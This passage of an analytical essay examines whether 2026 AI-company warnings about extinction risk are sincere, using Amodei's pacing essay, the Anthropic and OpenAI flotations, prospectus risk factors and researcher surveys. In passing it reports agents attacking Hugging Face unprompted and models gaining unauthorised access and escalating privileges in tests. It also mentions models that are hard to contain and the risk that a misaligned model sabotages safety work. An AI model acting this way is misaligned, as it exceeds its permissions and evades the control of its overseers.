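The two men didn't persuade everyone. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* called it "a curious time" to be resigning and talking up the technology's destructive power, with a flotation planned for the autumn. The magazine's newsletter writer, Jason Linkins, accepted that Coxon might be sincere but argued that such warnings excite investors anyway. The July statement makes it less likely that the campaign was arranged for the flotation, since hundreds of employees at several companies had signed it weeks earlier to raise similar concerns.

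### Amodei's essay

On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The forecast is about what such a group could do, so a 2027 without such an attack would not refute it.

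Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that the evaluators could check its safety work and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

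Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. He explained his change of mind by saying that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so trying to solve alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. With the models of 2026, he thought, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The pause proposed in 2023 would have stopped only work beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, and given Anthropic time to catch up, so self-interest alone would have been a reason to sign the letter. This counts against the cynical explanation that he changed his mind once Anthropic was ahead.

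Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." He later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new abilities from the public, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. That is a much smaller concession, because Amodei was worried about what happens inside the laboratories as well as what they release.

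The American and Chinese governments, the two that mattered most, rejected the calls to slow down. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

### The critics' case

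Dave Karpf, who often critiques essays by technology executives, and the blogger Scott Alexander both accept that Amodei believes what he writes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to delay the flotation. Karpf also argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which was winning the race and would stay ahead if all companies slowed down equally. Amodei himself presented it as a benefit that developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

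The plan for evaluators is Karpf's best example. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replied that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. He argued that an evaluator who sits among Anthropic's staff and does similar work for a fraction of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. His claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is less fair, because Amodei asked governments to require the same access at other companies.

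ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report by Garance Burke, raised the same problem. Experts, including former government evaluators, told Burke that the companies appeared to want public favour and the power to set the terms of their own safety checks, just when they needed fresh capital. The most important of those terms is who does the checking. Both companies kept the promise they had made in September, but they began by choosing their own evaluators. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, employee-like access. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations, and kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays.

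Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, repeated the distraction charge in Burke's report. "Once again we're talking about existential risk", she said, while armies already use AI systems to kill people. The report also listed hacking by AI agents among the subjects that the companies would prefer to avoid, but Amodei's essay rests largely on one such attack. Anthropic was not avoiding the subject of military use either, since it was fighting the government in court over the consequences of refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

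Anthropic also released a new model ten days after the essay. This did not break Amodei's promise, because he had ruled out a halt and the model must have been largely finished before he wrote. But the release does show how little the promise restricts, since he defined pacing as taking "adequate time" to make models safe, and a company can claim to have done that for almost any release.

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the debate over sincerity misses the point, because a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising" whatever the speaker intends. His own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI complicates this argument. He found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs, so AI companies apparently prefer to promise help with office work when they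 advertise to the general public. Investors may respond to different messages, but Serazio offers no evidence about them.

### What the warnings cost

A company that delays a profitable step because of a danger gives better evidence of sincerity than one that only writes about the danger. OpenAI seemed to do this twice. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Altman told Fortune that going public in 2026 would be inadvisable, mainly because of growing concern about AI safety. *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, put the expected proceeds of the flotation at $60 billion or more. An OpenAI spokesperson also told Burke that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

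Both sacrifices may have been smaller than they sound. Globes acknowledged that OpenAI might have been planning to delay its flotation anyway. In October the company was hurrying to sign up private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before Anthropic's listing, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), so it could postpone the flotation and still raise money. OpenAI also released new models in November, so the pause in training either was short or did not affect models already close to completion. Still, if OpenAI had only wanted to exploit the alarm, it could have filed its prospectus while everybody was talking about its technology.

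Warnings can also hurt a company in court. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Executives will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack after spending years predicting that AI systems will escape control, and marketing does not usually give opposing lawyers this kind of evidence.

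### The prospectus as a legal document

In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would word a risk factor about the end of civilisation. On 26 October, Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company shared this concern. Risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or 28 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

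The passage may have a routine explanation in American securities law, though readers could also take it as a confession or an unusually bold advertisement. SEC rules require a company to describe the important factors that make its shares risky. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a flotation can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement about something important or was misleading because of something it left out. They don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

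Warnings also give companies direct legal protection, because courts have held that an optimistic forecast is not misleading if specific warnings accompany it. Congress wrote a similar protection into law in 1995 but excluded first-time share offerings, so a company going public has to rely on the courts' version and has even more reason to be thorough. Lawyers add risks freely because a company that omits a danger may face claims for billions of dollars if it arrives, whereas no shareholder loses money or sues over a listed danger that never does.

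This is why long lists of risks are normal. Jay Ritter, who studies flotations at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's list was still extreme, at 69,800 words compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But the list from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ran to 50,400. Many of Anthropic's pages concern ordinary business problems, such as its dependence on chips from Taiwan and on cloud providers that also compete with it. The risks also include Amodei's personal reputation, as *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports.

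Even the prospectus's passages on safety follow the usual form. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports its warning that if Anthropic fails to manage the risks of AI, its brand, finances and results could suffer. The law deals with harm to shareholders, and a prospectus mentions a catastrophe because it would also hurt the business.

Fear of lawsuits explains warnings about survivable disasters better than warnings about extinction, because no shareholders would be left to sue after extinction. Anthropic probably had to mention existential risk because its leaders had already done so in public. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent. If the prospectus had left out this danger and a smaller disaster then lowered the share price, buyers could have asked why, since the chief executive discussed it in interviews. The passage therefore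 adds little to what Anthropic had said for years, although the company was now legally responsible for the wording.

The parts about past events are more informative because, unlike a warning about humanity's future, they are specific enough for a court to test. A company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. A federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its data when Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, already had. Anthropic accordingly disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond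 their assigned tasks.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks that AI may well kill everyone, found the prospectus too calm. Writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He thought Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The filing also offered reassurance. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) noted that the company presented itself as best placed to handle the risks. If Anthropic believed that fear of extinction attracts investors, it missed its best opportunity to use that fear. The lawyers' dislike of vivid language may explain some of this restraint, as well as the prospectus's mild account of job losses.

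The prospectus supports the critics more strongly on recursive self-improvement. Read with what Amodei wrote in September, it shows that Anthropic considers the process dangerous and intends to pursue it. Amodei wrote that it must be "pursued very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz reads the October filing as making it the core of the business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit evaluators but will not slow down by itself. Anthropic told investors that competition might make its models' abilities "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also warned that Claude does a growing share of the company's coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect misalignment.

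### AI washing

Companies that overstate what their AI can do run a different legal risk. Regulators call such overstatement AI washing, a phrase that people also use for blaming ordinary layoffs on AI. In March 2024 the SEC announced its first such cases, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. The two firms paid a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. According to the indictment, he raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

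These cases concern statements about what a product does now, which investigators can check against the company's records. They give Anthropic good reason to be careful when it tells investors how much code Claude writes or how many customers it has. But there is no obvious way to punish a company for overstating what its product might do to humanity. A warning that begins "AI could" is an opinion about the future, and a shareholder who believed it and bought shares loses nothing if the disaster doesn't happen.

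The law thus leaves room for the charge that AI warnings are advertising. A company that wanted to impress investors with its power would be safer exaggerating a warning than making a false boast, because the boast would be fraud and the warning would look prudent. The calm tone that annoyed Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic did not do this in its prospectus.

### What investors paid

In the largest flotation in history, Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its target range of $70 to $78. Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day at $111.50. The price rose to $114.99, then fell to $97.17 by the close, 17 percent above the offer price. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

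Reports of what this made the company worth range from nearly $1.3 trillion to more than $2 trillion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) used a price from early in the day. NDTV's *Anthropic IPO Raises $81.3 Billion. Stock Soars, Then Slips. What Comes Next?* gave closing values of nearly $1.3 trillion and about $1.77 trillion. The lower closing value counts only existing shares. The higher, "fully diluted" value also counts shares that Anthropic has promised to employees but not yet handed over, as *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) explains. The table applies both counts to three prices, and its values at the offer price are calculated from the closing values.

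| Share price | Existing shares only | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer) | about $1.1 trillion | about $1.5 trillion |
| $114.99 (highest on the first day) | about $1.5 trillion | just over $2 trillion |
| $97.17 (close) | about $1.3 trillion | about $1.8 trillion |

The much-quoted $1.5 trillion can therefore mean two different things. The closing value of existing shares, $1.3 trillion, is the single figure most comparable with the market values usually given for other companies.

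The combined stake of Anthropic's seven founders, about 10 percent, was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. They sold more than 23 million shares in the flotation, for about $1.9 billion. Fortune reported in October that each founder had pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Keeping those pledges would still leave them with about $30 billion between them.

Evidence that the warnings raised the price is much harder to find. In the week Coxon resigned, The New Republic gave the expected valuation as $2 trillion. The Paypers reported that in early October, after a month of front-page news about AI and human extinction, prospective buyers still thought up to $2 trillion was fair. Buyers cut the figure to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. They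 were evidently reacting to the company's finances and the market. Nobody knows what they would have offered if Coxon and Amodei had kept quiet, so the warnings may still have had a small effect in either direction.

Investors also had ordinary reasons to buy. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX suggested that some buyers may have feared missing a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. Another firm, Intropic, estimated that funds that track share indexes would buy up to 30 percent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Those funds buy whatever joins the index, regardless of what their managers think about the dangers of AI.

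### After the flotation

On 24 November, five days after trading began, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than those on sale and had found them hard to contain in tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

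Outsiders could check almost none of this, since the sources were insiders and the models were secret. The story appears to fit the advertising charge, because customers and investors would learn from it that much better models exist. But shareholders make money only from models the company can sell, and the report gave them reason to doubt that the company could sell its best ones. The report also appeared too late to affect the offer price.

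On 30 November, OpenAI made the most concrete proposal of the year. According to The Next Web, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a measure.

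Unlike Amodei's "adequate time", numerical limits would make it possible to catch a company breaking its word. But they would bind OpenAI only if its rivals agreed to them, the condition both companies had set in June for a slowdown. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected to the measure. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought that limiting it would push laboratories to improve their models through more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results.

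## Tests for telling a warning from promotion

Arguments about AI warnings often treat three questions as one: whether the speaker means it, whether the warning helps the speaker's business, and whether the danger is real. In the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleague Evan Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (quoted in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). His statement is a reply to critics who think the fear is an act, but not to those who think Anthropic profits from it, and it is only indirect evidence that the danger is real.

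Someone who profits from warning about AI may still be sincere and right, and even an insincere warning can turn out to be true. A financial interest therefore can't refute a warning, but it is a good reason to check the evidence before accepting it, just as an umbrella buyer might look at the sky before trusting a seller's forecast of rain. In an interview described by SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Google DeepMind researcher Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

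### How much a motive should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how a motive weakens testimony. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some danger is real. Suppose also that a chief executive would warn of it in 90 percent of cases where it was real and, because warnings are good for business, in 80 percent of cases where it was not. In 100 such cases, the executive would warn in 18 of the 20 where the danger was real and in 64 of the 80 where it was not. Of those 82 warnings, 18 would be correct, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 20 percent to about 22 percent.

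A scientist with nothing to sell would also warn in 90 percent of the real cases, but in only 30 percent of the others. That makes 18 correct warnings and 24 false ones, so a warning from the scientist raises the chance to about 43 percent. As a formula:

chance after a warning = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × rate of false warnings)

The executive's warning is almost worthless as evidence, but it does not make the danger less likely. Even a warning from someone who always warns, whether or not the danger is real, would leave the chance at 20 percent. A critic is therefore wrong to conclude from the motive alone that the danger is imaginary.

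A sincere person who expects every powerful technology to end in disaster might also warn in 80 percent of the safe cases, and that warning would be no better evidence of danger than the executive's. The same reasoning applies to reassurance. If regulation would hurt a company, its head has a reason to deny the danger whether or not it exists.

Most tests of AI warnings estimate how likely the speaker would have been to give the same warning if there were no danger. Scott Alexander used three of them in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published on 15 October 2026, between Anthropic's call for a slowdown and its flotation. He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders said the same things before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". He concluded that the charges of advertising, distraction and capture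 are all "clearly false".

### Do people without a stake agree?

Alexander's main evidence is a survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In December 2024 her team asked researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

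Most of these researchers were academics, and Grace's team thinks the survey under-represents staff of the leading companies, who now publish less at such venues. That helps here, because the question is what people outside those companies think, though it would be a flaw in a survey of the whole field.

The survey respondents do not all want what AI companies' leaders want, or what the companies' critics want. Asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster, 34 percent slower and 29 percent the current pace. More than 80 percent were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information, while 46 percent were seriously concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. But 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety.

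The obvious objection to the survey is its response rate. Of the 19,874 people Grace's team invited, 2,052 replied, or about 10 percent. The team analysed 1,580 answers after removing people invited by mistake. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey exaggerates the worry. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more were three times as likely to reply as the rest, which would be a severe bias. Their true share would be about 26 percent instead of 51. That would make a much less impressive headline, but it would still represent thousands of researchers.

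Grace had defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 survey, which had a 15 percent response rate. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. The best argument in the defence is that people who had given little or no thought to machines smarter than humans also gave a median answer of 5 percent, even though they had no strong feelings to draw them to the survey.

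That result protects the survey against one criticism, but if people who had barely considered the subject gave the same number as everyone else, the number may reflect vague unease more than professional knowledge. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Grace doesn't regard the answers as reliable forecasts either. She thinks they are useful because they counter the claim people used to make that nobody who worked on AI was worried.

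A larger survey seems to contradict hers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked respondents to name their own concerns, and existential risk ranked low.

| | AI Impacts | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | December 2024 | June and July 2024 |
| People invited | 19,874 | 99,516 |
| Answers analysed | 1,580 | 4,260 |
| Answers analysed as a share of invitations | 8.0% | 4.3% |
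| Question | chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | median of 10% | 3.4% named existential risk |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Measured the same way, their response rate was lower than Grace's.

The two results are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3.4 percent also leaves out related answers from the 4 percent who named the difficulty of controlling AI or aligning it with human values, and the 1 percent who named human disempowerment. The more important disagreement is about what to ask. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking people for the probability of extinction steers them towards a subject few would raise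 themselves, and hides how uncertain those people are. But their question allows only one worry each, so it can't show how seriously people take their second or third.

The larger survey supports Alexander's narrower point. Company researchers were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more likely to name hype as their main concern. If companies were producing the fear of AI, their own researchers should be the most frightened.

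His claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" is stronger than either survey supports. Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10 percent within a decade, while Grace's main question set no time limit. The answers are also two years old, and Alexander expects new ones would be higher. A small poll in October 2026 gives some support. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 percent of 103 researchers found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

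Alexander also appeals to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives Hinton's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 10 to 20 percent, Bengio's as 20 percent and LeCun's as less than 0.01 percent. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. This is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google, as Alexander's own essay mentions, but Hinton left that job to speak freely. Alexander points out that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anyone who discounts Dario Amodei's warnings because of his company should discount LeCun's reassurance too. The other two prizewinners are worried and have no obvious commercial reason to be.

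### Shared funders and friends

Someone who owns no shares in an AI company can still have adopted their opinion from the people who run one, received a grant from them, or made friends through them. Warnings from two scientists like the one in the invented example would raise the chance from 20 to about 69 percent if the scientists had reached their conclusions separately, but only to 43 percent, the same as after one warning, if the second had simply trusted the first.

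People who warn about AI and people who build it do share a social world. Many of its members belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or effort. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* (2023), urged the movement to give up its "all-too-close ties to the AI industry". Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has worked at the company since 2025.

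In his essay, Alexander lists Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit, among the people whose warnings cannot be corporate. He later quotes Dario Amodei in 2017 describing OpenAI's safety team, which then consisted of Amodei and Christiano, but does not remark on the connection. The two had also written a well-known paper together. In September 2026 Christiano said there was a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Christiano may well be right, but because he worked closely with Amodei, his agreement is weaker evidence than a stranger's would be.

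The objection is much weaker against the survey. In 2023 only about 10 percent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in smarter-than-human machines, and Grace treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who belonged to the safety community. A group that small cannot account for half of all respondents in the later survey. The people running the survey have ties to that community, which could have influenced the questions they asked. Grace doubts that funders influenced the results, partly because money for this kind of work has been easy to find and partly because her team spent about $100,000 paying respondents to reduce bias.

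Friendships among the people who warn about AI are also weak evidence that the warnings are marketing. People who have spent years convincing each other of a danger may all be wrong, but they are sincere. Despite their close ties, they also disagree about the AI companies, and some of the longest-standing members of this circle, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, want governments to shut down the companies' most advanced work.

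### Did the speaker say so before having a company?

On 27 October 2013, two years before OpenAI existed, Amodei discussed the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Yudkowsky and others. The institute was already trying to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. MIRI (2014) described Amodei as a biophysics researcher at Stanford. The 62-page transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, opens with Karnofsky explaining that he, Amodei and a third guest often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad.

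The meeting shows that Amodei took the subject seriously when he had nothing to sell, but it doesn't show how likely he then thought a catastrophe was. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. Alexander also cites a *New Yorker* report about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired that year as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise money and win. Amodei's September 2026 proposal that companies slow down together is a version of what he wanted in 2017.

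The evidence on Sam Altman is thinner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, when he was already a prominent technology investor.

A long-held belief that AI is dangerous is good evidence against the theory that someone invented the danger for a stock market flotation. It doesn't explain why a company publishes a warning in a particular week, or how its press office words it. It is also weak evidence that the danger is real, because people who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely than others both to fear it and to start companies that build it. Such founders will have a long record of warnings even if they are wrong about how powerful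 AI will become.

The test can also count against people who changed their minds because they learned something. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades before he began warning the public in 2023. If he did so because the systems had become more capable than he expected, his late warning reflects more evidence than an early one would have. People who start warning late deserve suspicion only if their interests changed at the same time as their opinions.

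### Would the plan make commercial sense?

A company that persuades people its product might kill everyone gives them a strong reason to ban it. The warnings of 2026 made a ban more likely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, reports that Representative Greg Casar became convinced of the danger by reading Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book. Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, went to Washington for a meeting planned with one member of Congress, and about six came through with anxious questions.

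Mowshowitz adds that AI companies discourage their employees from discussing existential risk, mainly through social pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. He thinks that if such talk were marketing, companies would encourage it, and their most worried staff would not have to resign to speak. Coxon similarly wrote on the day he resigned, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press "to sound sensible".

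These points count strongly against the simple advertising charge, that more fear always means more sales, but are weaker against the charge that the company wants people moderately afraid. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a hostile account of the safety movement, accepts that most people who warn about AI are sincere, but accuses Anthropic of offering "a commercially useful version" of their belief, in which AI could destroy humanity but careful companies can manage the risk. A firm with that message would want its chief executive to discuss the danger in measured terms and its engineers to keep quiet, which is roughly what Mowshowitz and Coxon describe.

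Alexander's first two arguments don't answer this version, because they mostly show that the fear is genuine, which critics such as Dave Karpf had already conceded. The useful question is whether companies use their sincere fears to promote themselves. Neither the commercials that Michael Serazio studied nor Anthropic's prospectus suggests that they do this with customers or investors. That leaves recruitment, where a reputation for caution probably helps a company hire researchers who share its worries, though nobody has measured by how much.

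Research motivated by sincere fear of AI can also make a company money, even if the company never issues a public warning. An essay in Reboot, an online technology magazine, argues that researchers who set out to prevent human extinction by making models follow human wishes ended up solving the older problem of "building a product that people will pay for". A chatbot that reliably does what its user wants is safer in some ways and much easier to sell.

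Asking whether a plan makes sense also assumes that somebody made one, which even Kayser-Bril doubts. A message that harms the whole industry may still help one company against its rivals, or help it this year but lead to stricter laws later. It is reasonable to call a secret plot to frighten the public into buying software "incredibly dumb", but a company could still try it.

### Does the warning cost the speaker anything?

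In the invented example, the executive warned in 80 percent of the safe cases because warning was profitable. If each warning had cost a million dollars, an executive who didn't believe in the danger would have kept quiet. A warning that costs the speaker money is therefore better evidence that the speaker believes it.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Alexander writes that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares, but Kokotajlo did not know it would when he refused. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team at Google DeepMind was working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already advancing too fast. Coxon gave up Anthropic shares two months before he would have owned them.

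Alexander mentions dozens of similar cases, but it is hard to know how many to expect. People who leave an AI company because they are frightened make news, unlike those who leave because they are bored or stay because they think the fear is silly. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had the same difficulty when it filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of AI companies and published 12. According to SMARTmania, Palisade's staff acknowledge that they found people through their own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety researchers are over-represented.

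Sacrifice also doesn't show that a belief is correct, since people have given up far more than shares for beliefs that turned out to be false. Leaving can also bring rewards, such as public attention or a job at a nonprofit, though these are probably worth less than the salary to most engineers.

Requiring speakers to give something up would also disqualify some honest ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he calls absurdly high, and says he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risk. If he is right about his work, resigning to prove his sincerity would make the world slightly more dangerous. His salary is a reason to check what his work achieves, but it is not enough to decide whether he should stay.

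### Can outsiders check it?

The speaker's motive doesn't matter if outsiders can confirm the claim. They can confirm a flaw in an operating system, for example, whatever the company that found it hoped to gain. Predictions of extinction are much harder to check. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

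Waiting to see whether humanity survives would do little to show which extinction forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 0.01 percent. Both think survival is the most likely outcome, so survival would do little to refute either forecast. If humanity is still here in 2036, someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasters should have about 53 percent confidence in the optimist and 47 percent in the pessimist.

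People can check the steps by which a warning says AI would cause harm. Scripps News asked how software might get from hacking computers to killing people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI's development, suggested that a much smarter system could trick a scientist into making and releasing a virus, since many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replied that making a virus requires the right ingredients, order, temperature and environment, and that one misplaced piece ruins it. He argued that if making a virus were easy, designing drugs would be too.

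This exchange is far more useful than an exchange of probabilities, because researchers can investigate each part of it. They can test whether AI helps novices through the laboratory steps Xing described, and whether it can talk people into harmful acts. They can also study incidents. Outside investigators examined how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and traced more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The investigation confirmed that a large group of agents can coordinate an attack nobody ordered, though it could not confirm that a later group will take over the world.

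Grace gives the best reason not to dismiss warnings that still can't be tested. Whether a government regulates a technology or leaves it alone, it is betting on a guess about the future. If it ignores every untestable warning, it is betting that those warnings are wrong. But a company that keeps the relevant records secret cannot use this defence, because it has chosen to prevent others from checking its claims.

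### Does the remedy bind the speaker?

A speaker who believes in the danger should accept limits on their own work. Preferring limits on other people's work suggests that they want an advantage. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, thinks the companies fail this test. According to SMARTmania, when Amodei and Altman called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, he told Reuters that they were exaggerating the problem of coordination and could simply stop on their own.

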